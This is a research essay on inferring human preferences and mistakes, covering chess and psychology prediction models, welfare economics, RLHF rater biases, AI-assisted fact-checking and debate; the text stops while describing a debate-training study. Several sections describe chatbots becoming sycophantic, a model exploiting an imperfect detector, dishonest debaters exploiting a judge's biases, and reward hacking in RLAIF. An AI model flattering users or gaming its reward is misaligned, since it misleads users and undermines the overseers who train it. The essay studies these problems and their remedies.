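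Some evidence suggests that biases carry over between similar tasks. Maia-3 learned only from blitz games, in which players have a few minutes each, yet in the tests for *Matilda* it predicted moves in slower rapid games better than Maia-2, which had trained on rapid games. Maia-3 is a better model in other ways, so this doesn't show that people make the same mistakes at both speeds, but their habits can't be completely different. Error models also seem to carry over from a group to its members. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) reports that adapting Maia-2 to individual players raised its average accuracy by only 0.5%. That could mean that a player's rating already captures most of what is predictable about their moves, though the paper treats accuracy as a poor measure of individual style.

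*Modeling the Centaur* (2024) tested Maia in positions unlike those it had learned from. The researchers paired it with Leela against Stockfish and picked one partner's recommendation at random for each move, which led to positions that human players would seldom reach. They then checked Maia's recommendations for biases that earlier research had documented in people. Most of the biases were still there, but one exception was people's tendency to avoid moving pieces backwards, which Maia's recommendations showed no more than Leela's did. A model can therefore keep some human biases in unfamiliar positions and lose others, though the test doesn't show what people would do in those positions.

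Other evidence suggests that even a small change in circumstances can affect how people choose. Read and van Leeuwen's employees chose different snacks depending on whether they had just eaten and how soon the snack would arrive. A model that learned their habits from orders placed after lunch would have been wrong about the same people at four o'clock. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) presents a method for teaching robots that allows for this sort of change. People demonstrate a task in their own way, then again after the robot has drawn their attention to something they neglected. The method assumes a single reward function but gives the two sets of demonstrations different rationality parameters. This seems sensible, but the researchers tuned the parameters with simulated feedback, so they haven't measured how much attention changes real people's mistakes.

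Researchers could test transfer more directly by learning people's biases in one activity with known goals, then using those biases to infer their goals in another. For example, they could learn what mistakes someone makes at chess, then watch the same person play a trading game and guess which of several targets the experimenter had set. If the guesses got worse only slowly as the activities became less alike, it would be more reasonable to rely on the method for decisions about careers or roads.

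Nobody could check the final step in the same way, because scoring the machine's guesses about what people want from a city would require already knowing what they want. Shah no longer expected to learn people's wants this way. He told Filan that watching one person wouldn't reveal what a good city looks like, and that he would rather have an AI system that read about how others had designed cities, surveyed the future residents, and kept checking its plans with the person who asked for them.

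## Whether predicting people accurately would reveal their mistakes

In 2015, Christiano expected that ordinary progress in AI would yield good predictions of human behaviour. Eleven years later, researchers have models that each predict people's choices across more than a hundred psychology experiments. These models bear on his second claim, that a model of human imperfections is unlikely to be easier to write down than a complete model of human behaviour. If modelling people's imperfections and modelling their behaviour were the same job, better predictions should have brought better accounts of people's mistakes.

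### How well models predict behaviour

The best-known of these models is Centaur, introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wrote out 160 experiments as plain text, including the instructions, what each participant saw and every choice they made. In many of the experiments, people chose repeatedly between slot machines with unknown payouts. In others, they memorised things or learned to sort objects into categories. The collection, called Psych-101, covers 60,092 participants and about 10.7 million choices. The researchers then added a small set of parameters to Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, and trained those parameters to predict each choice from the text before it.

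They kept a tenth of the participants for testing and scored the models by log loss, using the probability each model gave to a person's actual choice. Centaur averaged 0.44, Llama without the extra training 0.58, and a collection of specialised psychological models 0.56. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 64%, 56% and 57% for the actual choice. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

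Centaur also did better than Llama on experiments it hadn't trained on. One replaced the spaceships in a familiar task with magic carpets, and another added a third slot machine to a task that usually had two. On logic questions, which the researchers had deliberately left out of the training data, Centaur gave people's answers a typical probability of only 19%, compared with 15% for Llama.

A newer model predicts many of the same kinds of choices with far less machinery. Binz and Schulz (2026), in *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, built CORE from a few long-established principles of psychology. It has a stack of memories that store the difference between what happened and what the model expected, and it forgets at a rate that depends on the context. They fitted it to about 7 million choices from 137 experiments. CORE predicted new participants' choices better than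 Centaur in 47 of 62 studies, although Centaur has roughly a hundred thousand times as many parameters. (Some of this gap may come from the data, because Centaur was originally trained on an older and smaller collection.)

Binz and Schulz also used CORE as a simulated participant in the experiments, and it reproduced 50 of the 67 effects reported in the original studies. The effects it missed include two that a model of human error would need: people's answers to moral dilemmas change with the wording, and adding an inferior third product can make shoppers care more about quality and less about price. CORE did worst on language and social judgement, perhaps because it was trained only on transcripts of experiments.

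Predictions about particular people outside the laboratory are less accurate. Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, trained a model called Chiron on questionnaires, essays and online posts, then had it predict answers they had withheld. Its average accuracy over 29 domains was 50%, compared with 39% to 42% for leading general-purpose language models. Much of the behaviour tested was answering questionnaires, which is very different from running a company.

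### How much the critics' objections matter

Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argue that Centaur models behaviour without modelling cognition. A real theory of memory rules some things out, such as memories becoming easier to recall over time. Centaur could learn to predict a creature whose memory worked that way just as readily, so its success with people reveals little about how they think. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises related concerns about inferring matching mechanisms from matching behaviour. Critics have also found that Centaur can recall far more digits than any person and give reaction times too fast for a human.

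*Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* raises another objection, that Centaur may hardly use the task. Someone who has pressed the left button nine times will probably press it again, whatever the experiment is about. Two groups of critics reported that Centaur kept most of its accuracy when they removed the instructions or left only the person's earlier choices, though each group tested only four experiments.

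Oh and Gobet (2026) partly answer this objection in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*. They trained fourteen smaller models on Psych-101, then replaced the details of what participants saw and what feedback they received with generic placeholders. The models lost about 76% of what they had gained from training and did worse than chance, so earlier choices alone can't explain their accuracy.

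Oh and Gobet also found that models with as few as 0.6 billion parameters could match their 70-billion-parameter reproduction of Centaur at predicting how new participants would behave in familiar experiments. The models' scores were so close that they may have been near the limit of what anyone could predict, with the rest of people's behaviour effectively random. On eighteen unfamiliar experiments, the scores varied more, and only three of the fourteen models beat the best language model that had not been trained on human choices.

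Christiano's argument doesn't depend on how these disputes are resolved, because he assumes the machine can perfectly predict everything a person would do. The disputes matter more for anyone who hopes to extract an error model from a real predictor. A model that has learned that people repeat their past choices won't reveal why they repeat a bad one, or whether they would stop if the circumstances changed.

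### Why training on choices marks none of them as wrong

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur only on the parts of the text that recorded people's responses, so the training rewarded the model for giving a high probability to whatever the person did. Suppose Alice eats doughnuts on 70% of evenings and goes to the café on the rest. A model that predicts doughnuts with a probability of 70% has an average log loss of 0.61. A model that corrects her, and predicts the café with a probability of 70%, has a loss of 0.95. Training would push the second model towards the first, whether she regretted every doughnut or none.

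In some experiments, the rules provide the missing standard for judging choices. If researchers know a slot machine's payouts and the participant is supposed to earn points, they can compare Centaur's prediction with the best available choice, much as they can compare Maia's predicted chess move with Stockfish's.

A model trained to give correct answers might seem a more general standard. Developers usually begin with a *base model*, which has learned to predict text, and then train it further to follow instructions or reason well. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of model on Psych-201, a collection of 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people. The further training made models worse at predicting people in almost every comparison, and the gap was wider in newer generations. The researchers suggest that base models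 capture human biases, which training in correct reasoning then overwrites. The average effect was small, but we would expect it if predicting people and being right are different skills.

Comparing the two models could work well for finding slips in logic, by counting as a mistake anything that the base model predicts and the reasoning model avoids. For a choice like what to have for lunch, the reasoning model's answer depends partly on what its developers rewarded, so the comparison would measure how far people depart from the developers' idea of a good answer.

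### Whether mistakes are as hard to model as behaviour

Christiano's view is that modelling people's mistakes is as hard as modelling their behaviour. The best argument for this is that anything that affects what someone does, including their hunger, their mood and who is with them, can also affect the size of their mistakes. A complete model of their mistakes therefore requires everything in a complete model of their behaviour.

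Modelling people's mistakes may be even harder than modelling their behaviour, because it also requires knowing their reward function. Researchers can test whether a new version of Centaur is better by trying it on more people, but they can't test an error model this way unless they already know what those people wanted. CORE's success suggests that a fairly small model may capture much of human behaviour, at least in the laboratory. If so, the claim that mistakes are as hard to model as behaviour is less discouraging than it was in 2015, and most of the remaining difficulty is in finding a standard to test error models against.

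But an error model can be useful without being complete. If a bathroom scale reads two kilos too heavy, we can correct it without knowing what the next person will weigh. Similarly, a machine could use the records of finished projects to correct planners' forecasts. In such cases, modelling the mistake is much easier than modelling the behaviour.

A good predictor can help researchers find a short description of how people decide. In one experiment, people used four experts' ratings to choose between two products. Binz and colleagues asked a language model to describe the participants' strategy, and it generated the hypothesis that people count the positive ratings and follow the most reliable expert when there is a tie. The researchers looked at choices that Centaur predicted correctly and this rule did not, and found that people sometimes followed a more reliable expert against the majority.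 A weighted mixture of the two rules fitted the choices about as well as Centaur did. But to measure how far that mixture falls short of the best strategy, researchers would need to know how much each expert's rating should count.

Even the bathroom scale needs a known weight to calibrate it. Christiano's claim therefore seems right about complete models, but too pessimistic about partial models in cases where people can check the outcome. When they can't check it, as when a planner weighs a new road against the houses in its way, better modelling won't help until someone supplies a standard for judging the choice, and psychologists and economists have proposed several.

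### Biases as a good use of limited thought

*Resource rationality* is the theory that people make the best use of the time, memory and attention they have. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, define the best way of thinking as the one that maximises

expected value of the resulting action − cost of the thinking,

among all the ways of thinking that the person's brain can carry out.

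Some systematic biases follow from this definition. Suppose someone guesses the price of a flight by starting from a number they have just seen, which is £40 too high. Each step of thought halves the error but takes 3 units of effort. Each pound of error left at the end is as bad as 1 unit of effort.

| Steps of thought | Remaining error | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | £40 | 40 |
| 1 | £20 | 23 |
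| 2 | £10 | 16 |
| 3 | £5 | 14 |
| 4 | £2.50 | 14.5 |

The best plan is to stop after three steps, with a guess that is still £5 too high. People who think this way will always err towards the number they started from, which is called anchoring. If the penalty for errors were ten times as large, the best plan would be to take seven steps, which leaves an error of about 31 pence.

This looks like the standard that Christiano's machine lacks. The extra steps take a computer little time, so it can pursue the same goal and remove the last £5. The theory could also replace a long list of biases with one principle and a few measurable limits, as Zhu and colleagues did in deriving lingering and double-checking from a single forgetting rate.

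The formula needs a goal before it can be used to identify mistakes. In the flight example, we assumed that the person wanted an accurate price. Without such an assumption, a researcher might look for the goal that human brains serve most efficiently, which Christiano expected to be something like reproductive success. A strong appetite for sugar and fat is a sensible shortcut for an animal that is often short of food, so Alice's lapses might hardly be mistakes when judged by reproductive success.

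People also learn shortcuts during their lives, and many of these serve their own goals. A shopper who compares only prices may have found that reading every label isn't worth the time. But people learn from what feels rewarding, which evolution helped shape, so they can also learn habits that work against their goals, as Alice might because doughnuts feel rewarding to her.

A second objection is that a researcher who can freely choose how much effort thinking takes can make almost any behaviour look optimal. Orr and colleagues say that bounded rationality is meaningful only if its bounds are specified, and complain that Centaur specifies none. Researchers can answer this by measuring the effort separately, for example by checking whether people's guesses move further from the anchor when the stakes rise. But such a test would confirm the planner, and the experimenter would still have chosen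 the goal. Resource rationality is therefore more promising for shortening the error model than for finding out what people want.

### Judging welfare from choices that conflict

The economists Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to judge what is good for people without inferring a hidden goal. They describe each choice by the options available and by the circumstances that shouldn't affect their value, such as the order of a menu. Their criterion is that

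x is unambiguously better than y if the person never chooses y when x is available.

Suppose Alice can have dinner at the café, eat doughnuts or go hungry. She picks the café on some evenings and doughnuts on others, but never goes hungry when either is available. The criterion ranks both meals above going hungry but doesn't rank them against each other. A machine that followed it would make sure she ate, but would have no reason to steer her away from the doughnuts.

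This caution protects Alice from a machine with the wrong theory of her mistakes, but also leaves the machine with little to do. If she skips dinner even once in a thousand evenings, the criterion no longer ranks anything. Real choices are noisy enough for this to happen often.

Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow researchers to discard some choices if there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options. They give the example of American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking the wrong way. Nobody concludes that they wanted to be hit by a car, because we know they misjudged where the traffic was coming from.

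It is much less clear that Alice misunderstands anything when a doughnut tempts her, because she knows what it is and how she will feel in the morning. Bernheim has questioned economists' habit of treating the far-sighted choice as a person's true preference, since people may understand their options perfectly well both at the counter and when planning ahead. On this approach, a machine could correct Alice's false beliefs about opening hours but might have to leave her temptation uncorrected.

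### Whether there is a rational agent inside

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object to a picture of people that they find in much of behavioural economics, in which a rational agent with consistent preferences sits inside a psychological shell that distorts how those preferences are expressed in behaviour. On this view, the economist's job is to remove the distortions and recover the preferences. Inverse reinforcement learning has much the same structure, with the reward function as the inner agent and the planner as the shell.

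Infante and colleagues argue that psychology gives no reason to believe that people have an inner rational agent whose preferences are distorted by mistakes. Suppose a customer in a cafeteria takes cake when the cake is at the front of the display, and fruit when the fruit is. The usual explanation is that limited attention or weak self-control has distorted a real preference for one of them. Infante and colleagues imagine someone with the same tastes and feelings but with unlimited attention, knowledge and willpower. This person might still feel more like cake when it is at the front. This would not be an error of reasoning, because logic doesn't determine how much anyone should like cake. Removing every mistake may therefore leave preferences that still depend on the display.

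Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a machine can't tell from behaviour alone which decomposition into preferences and biases is right. Infante and colleagues doubt that there is always a right decomposition, which would be a different problem for the machine from unidentifiability.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied in *On the Econ within* (2016) that economists can correct identifiable mistakes without believing in an inner agent. If someone picks a dish because they misread the menu, we don't need a theory of their mind to ask what they would have picked if they had read it correctly. Bernheim made a related argument in *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (2021). He accepts that people may form some judgements on the spot, and would respect them when people understand their options, even if this leaves some options unranked.

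Both replies seem right about misread menus, where the person would agree at once that they had made a mistake. They help less with the display of cake and fruit. Sugden's own answer is to value people's opportunities to get whatever they turn out to want, rather than try to satisfy their preferences. That would suit a machine that serves lunch, but a city deciding whether to demolish houses for a road can't keep both options open.

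### Ratings with no preference behind them

The same doubt applies to the ratings that developers use to train chatbots. As Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion. When asked the same political question months later, many give an almost unrelated answer. Others have relevant views but build an answer from whatever comes to mind, so their answer changes with the question's wording.

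Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such answers in two collections of ratings. In PRISM, people scored chatbot replies. In *PluriHarms* (2026), 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, from 0 to 100. They compared the same person's ratings of very similar items and counted a difference of 15 points or more as inconsistent. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 in PluriHarms.

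In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM cases, the prompt and reply were identical each time. One person gave a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 cases reflected no real preference, 14 reflected a preference made up on the spot, 4 came from confusion about the task, and 1 reflected a real but unsettled view. These counts cover only inconsistent ratings, so they don't mean that most ratings reflect no real preference.

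In PluriHarms, ratings of equivalent prompts differed by more than 30 points in 17% of comparisons. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety controls and 0 to much the same request in different words. But the analysis of wording used only seven pairs of prompts, and one researcher decided which pairs were equivalent.

To find out whether inconsistency affects the overall verdict, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy. For each person and theme, they calculated

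inconsistency = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / variance expected from a random set of their ratings.

People below the median on this measure rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average than people above it. This figure is the gap between the two halves, although the paper's abstract describes it as a shift in mean ratings from filtering out inconsistent raters. If the halves are the same size and rated the same prompts, dropping the inconsistent half would raise the overall mean by about 6.6 points.

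The paper also reports that filtering changes the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50. Drawing only from the consistent half of raters, instead of from everyone, flipped the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the inconsistent half flipped 11. The reported figure seems to add these two counts, since 28 of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms is 18.7%. Removing the inconsistent raters would then change about 11% of verdicts, which is still a lot for a safety rule.

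A more serious problem is that the measure treats sensible distinctions as inconsistency. Someone who gives 5 to a question about preventing self-harm and 95 to a request for instructions has a high variance within the theme. Someone who gives both prompts 90 looks more consistent, and also stricter. Some of the link between consistency and strictness may therefore come from the formula. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that filtering raters in this way produces a better reward model.

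Even a perfect test of consistency would miss many systematic biases. A rater who always prefers flattering answers would pass, and so would Alice if she ate doughnuts every evening. Ghafouri and colleagues make a similar point about raters who consistently read "helpful" in a way the developers didn't intend. Inconsistency is evidence that a preference is missing or weak, but consistency is weaker evidence that a preference is free of error.

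When people have no preference, as with the reply to "Hello", a machine's wrong guess does them little harm. Wrong guesses matter more when people care about a question but haven't decided what they think. One person in PRISM gave the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model a score of 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. If raters form their views while they answer, the developers who write the questions partly decide which preferences the machine infers.

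## Correcting or assisting human judgement when language models are trained

Raters with settled opinions can still train a chatbot badly if they share a bias. The usual formula for comparisons treats their errors as random noise, so if most raters favour answers that agree with the user, the reward model learns to score agreement highly. Developers can model the raters' mistakes and correct for them, or help raters make fewer mistakes.

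### How training magnifies a shared bias

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study *sycophancy*, a chatbot's tendency to endorse a user's belief even when it is false. Suppose a user writes that going out with wet hair causes colds, and 60% of raters prefer an answer that agrees over one that corrects the user. With β = 1, the reward model learns to score the agreeing answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

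Training then makes high-reward answers more likely. In the idealised version that Shapira and colleagues analyse,

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(t × reward),

where t measures how hard the training pushes towards reward. If the chatbot originally agreed with this user 20% of the time, it agrees 65% of the time at t = 5 and 94% of the time at t = 10. The chatbot ends up far more one-sided than the raters were.

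Collecting data from users on both sides of an issue doesn't prevent the reward model from learning to favour agreement with the user, because raters can prefer agreement whichever side the user is on. But the reward can still favour correction when most raters prefer agreement in most comparisons, because the reward model averages the log-odds of the raters' choices, which gives extra weight to lopsided verdicts. Suppose 55% of raters prefer the agreeing answer in nine comparisons out of ten, but only 5% do in the tenth, where the correction is unusually good. The average log-odds for agreement are then about −0.11, so the reward slightly favours correction.

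Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or disputed the chatbot's first one. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and publicly available reward models scored them. Endorsing the mistake earned the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The researchers then had a chatbot write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the chatbot wrote more answers, the selected answer was sycophantic more often on the prompts where endorsing the mistake had earned the higher average reward, and less often on the rest.

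These reward models therefore favoured the truth on most prompts. The experiment didn't measure the raters whose preferences trained them, so it can't show that the raters caused the problem. But Shapira and colleagues cite earlier research in which raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness. Raters may find such answers more supportive, or they may share the user's misconception.

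Developers often check ratings by seeing whether raters agree. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* points out that this doesn't remove a bias caused by working conditions the raters share, since they will tend to agree on the biased answer.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the chatbot endorses a false belief. In the wet-hair example, a penalty of 0.41 would cancel the raters' bias exactly. They prove that the right penalty stops training from increasing sycophancy while otherwise changing the trained chatbot as little as possible. The penalty is a hand-written error model for a single bias, and it works only if a program can identify false beliefs and the answers that endorse them. Shapira and colleagues didn't test it, and they warn that a chatbot trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit the detector's errors.

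### Giving suspect comparisons less weight

Horter and colleagues propose a correction that covers many biases at once. They look for signs of a known bias in each comparison, whereas Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unreliable ratings by checking whether each rater was consistent.

One of their examples is the Linda problem. People read that Linda is outspoken, studied philosophy and cares about discrimination. Most then say she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

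Their method has four steps:

1. A language model reads the question, the two answers and the rater's choice, and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias.
2. The program sets β for that comparison to logistic(k(θ − D)).
3. The reward model trains on all the comparisons with the usual formula, using each comparison's own β.
4. The chatbot trains on the resulting rewards.

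The threshold θ is the value of D at which β is one half, and k controls how sharply β changes around θ. On their larger dataset, θ was 0.40 and k was 30. If D is 0.3, β is logistic(30 × 0.1) = logistic(3), or about 0.95. If D is 0.5, β is logistic(−3), or about 0.05.

Suppose three raters choose the biased answer to the Linda problem, each with a D of 0.5, and a fourth chooses the correct answer with a D of 0.3. If β is 1 for everyone, the best fit gives the biased answer a reward ln 3 ≈ 1.10 higher than the correct answer's. With the adjusted values of β, the best fit gives the correct answer a reward about 2.6 higher than the biased answer's.

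D depends on both the question and the rater's choice. Someone with statistical training who gets the Linda problem right has resisted the bias, so their answer should keep its full weight. When Horter and colleagues tried a version of D that measured only how likely the question was to cause bias, the benefit disappeared.

They tested the method on two sets of multiple-choice questions designed to elicit biases. One has 205 questions on 8 biases, and the other has about 30,000 cases on 30 biases, of which they used 29. They reduced each question to a pair of answers, one correct and one biased. They simulated biased raters instead of using people, marking the biased answer as preferred in three out of four labels, and later varied the proportion. The table shows how often the trained chatbot gave the correct answer on the larger dataset.

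| Biased labels for each correct one | β fixed at 1 | β adjusted for each comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Before this training, the model was right 42.4% of the time. Ordinary training on mostly biased labels therefore almost eliminated correct answers, while the adjusted version improved on the original model. Other fixed values of β did no better than β = 1, as expected, because a fixed β only changes the scale of the rewards. On the smaller dataset, the adjusted version scored 49.2% and the versions with a fixed β scored about 9% to 10%, but the test had only 21 questions.

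The method depends heavily on how well the detector recognises each bias. On the larger dataset, the detector picked out the biased answer in 82.2% of pairs. For the 21 biases where it was right more than 85% of the time, the chatbot's accuracy was over 80 percentage points higher than with ordinary training. For the four where it was right less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one point.

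### Where the detector gets its idea of a mistake

A language model can recognise the conjunction fallacy because people have written a great deal about it. It learns what counts as a mistake from human writing, including the work of psychologists who decided which answers are errors. For the larger dataset, Horter and colleagues also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find which biases the detector consistently got backwards, and reversed its scores for those. They chose k and θ by checking which values best separated correct answers from biased ones.

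These are all normative assumptions, so the method doesn't avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. It resembles Armstrong's suggestion that a machine could take a collection of psychology research as roughly true. That seems reasonable for the Linda problem, where logic determines the answer, but less so for Alice's doughnuts, which the detector would probably attribute to present bias. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism, but say they reinterpret people's choices only where long-running experiments have found people to be less rational.

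Giving a biased comparison less weight also differs from working out what it reveals about the raters' preferences. If all four raters had chosen the answer that the bias favours, the reward model would still learn that this answer was better, even with a very low β.

A model of the bias itself could do more. Suppose a rater is known to overvalue flattering answers by 2, and prefers a certain flattering answer to a plain one 60% of the time. With β = 1, the flattering answer seems better to them by 0.41, so the plain one is really better by 2 − 0.41 = 1.59. The rater's preference for the flattering answer is therefore good evidence that the plain one is better, but drawing this conclusion requires knowing the size of the bias as well as its direction.

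### What raters believe about the machine

A rater may also misjudge what the machine can do. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* that people judge an action partly by how well they expect the machine to carry it out and by what they expect it to do next.

Suppose a self-driving car can take a short road along a cliff, worth 10 if it arrives safely, or a longer inland road worth 6. Going over the cliff is worth −50. A rater who thinks the car drives perfectly prefers the cliff road. If the car actually has a 10% chance of going over, the cliff road is worth only 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the rater's preference teaches the car to take the worse road.

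In their model,

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(α(advantage of A − advantage of B)).

The *advantage* of an action is its value minus the average value of what the machine would otherwise do, with both values calculated for the machine as the rater imagines it. α plays the same role as β. Dandekar and colleagues argue that raters should imagine the best driver this car could become after training, which may be far from perfect.

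If a false belief makes a rater misjudge the value of one action by δ, the trained machine provably loses at most δ / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. The proof assumes that raters choose between single steps without noise and that the machine can learn each situation separately. With γ = 0.99, the limit is 100 times δ, so it offers little reassurance.

They also tested the idea on a simulated grid with a goal and cliffs. The machine moved at random some fraction of the time, and simulated raters assumed different values for that fraction when making their choices. The table gives the trained machine's average score.

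| Actual share of random moves | Raters assume none | Raters assume the actual share |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 7.92 |
| 10% | 3.11 | 1.47 |
| 30% | −4.07 | −3.70 |
| 50% | −8.45 | −7.36 |

Accurate beliefs gave the best score in three of the four cases, though the gain was small when 30% of the machine's moves were random. Underestimating a good machine lowered the score more. When the machine made no random moves but raters assumed that 30% of its moves were random, it scored 1.71 instead of 7.92.

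To see whether real people's preferences depend on such beliefs, the researchers showed one group a video of a car driving well and another a video of a car drifting across lanes and crashing. A third group saw neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, with one car in each pair driving faster and the other more cautiously. After quality checks, each group had 46 people.

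People who had seen the crash chose the cautious clip more often than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis used only answers given with extremely high confidence. The experiment shows that beliefs about a machine can change ratings, but nobody trained a car on these ratings to test whether accurate beliefs would make it drive better.

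Dandekar and colleagues advise developers to tell raters about a machine's known limitations and to show them its current behaviour between rounds of training. The examples should be representative, since a developer who hid the crashes could steer the ratings. Informing raters corrects their mistake directly, so the reward model doesn't need a formula for it. Other methods also help raters, but aim to let them reliably judge work they couldn't judge alone.

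### Dividing the work and criticising the answer

A person who can't judge a long report may be able to check its claims one at a time. Dividing the work this way is called *task decomposition*, and an AI system can do it. An AI system can also write a *critique* that points out possible flaws, so the person only has to confirm or reject them. In both cases, developers assume that people make fewer mistakes when they have help, instead of modelling those mistakes.

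This assumption can fail. If a rater has an independent 95% chance of judging each of a report's 20 claims correctly, the chance of getting all 20 right is only about 36%. The report might also leave out something important even if all its claims are true. Critiques work only if the rater can tell a real flaw from a plausible but mistaken one. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns that people may simply defer to an AI system that explains its answer persuasively.

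Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested several kinds of help on 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Their AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence.

Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, a majority vote of raters 80.6%, and the AI fact-checker 87.7%. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was lowest, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the human majority. Sending just those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Overall accuracy rose to 91.3% when those people could also see the search results and quotations the fact-checker had found.

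Raters who also saw the fact-checker's reasoning, verdict and confidence relied on it too much. Giving raters only the evidence helped when the fact-checker was right and did no harm when it was wrong. People and AI together did better than either alone, even though the AI was more accurate overall than people. Jain and colleagues report that CriticGPT, an earlier AI critic, did better than individual people, but that giving people its critiques didn't make them more accurate than CriticGPT alone.

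As raters became better at the task, the evidence stopped helping them, and the more leading forms of help made them less accurate. Developers would therefore have to keep testing whether their assistance still works, and they would need correct answers to test it against. In this experiment, the correct answers came from more careful human raters, so the test couldn't detect mistakes that those raters also made.

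### Letting two AI systems argue

In *debate*, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for different answers and a judge decides between them. The opposing system has an incentive to point out the flaw in a bad answer, so the judge doesn't have to find it. The method relies on true claims being easier to defend to that judge than false ones.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this on people with mistaken beliefs. They chose ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and wrote pairs of true and false claims about them. About half the participants began with a false belief about the topic in general. For example, someone who thought supersonic aircraft had never existed might have to judge a claim about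 how the United States regulated them.

Participants chose between two claims, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. In a comparison condition, called *consultancy*, a single AI system argued for one claim and answered the participant's questions. The study included 507 people across all conditions.

Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. These results favour debate, but people who start below 50% on a two-option question would improve even if the debate only confused them into guessing, which would account for nearly 9 of the 16 points gained. Accuracy after debate was also not much better than chance.

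Combining several people's verdicts after a debate worked better. When the researchers grouped participants and gave more weight to the confident ones, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting participants discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy further. Confidence was also a useful guide to individuals' accuracy. Of the people who had read a debate on the claim they were judging, 61.3% chose correctly, and this rose to 74.0% among those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100.

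The researchers also asked some participants about a different claim on the same topic, to see whether the debate had corrected the underlying belief. Accuracy was 58.4%, compared with 50.6% beforehand, but this was not significantly better than chance, so it is unclear whether people had corrected a general misconception or just learned the answer to one question.

Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop was not quite statistically significant. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief about the topic, debate reinforced the error, lowering its accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1%.

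AI judges have done better in other experiments. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested judges on claims about COVID-19, and the human participants held either mainstream or sceptical views. With debate, people were right 70.1% of the time, while AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time.

Carro and colleagues summarise earlier research in which debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Without that advantage, debate didn't consistently do better than asking the judge directly. They also cite a theoretical result that a judge's consistent errors could let a dishonest debater win. If a judge always trusts the more confident speaker, for example, debaters do best by sounding confident, whether or not their claims are true. So debate doesn't remove the problem of shared bias,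 and it may reward AI systems for finding biases that developers don't know about.

### Training with a critic

Most debate experiments measure how well a judge does with finished arguments. In training, the AI systems also learn from the judge's verdicts, so they have many chances to discover its weaknesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied this with an AI judge in place of human raters. (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback.)

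The researchers trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve mathematics problems, with a smaller model as the judge. In the ordinary version, the judge read each solution and decided whether the answer was right. In the debate version, the model being trained also acted as a critic, and the judge read the critic's objections before deciding. The judge voted eight times. If six votes favoured the solution, the solver got a reward of 0.75 and the critic got 0.25.

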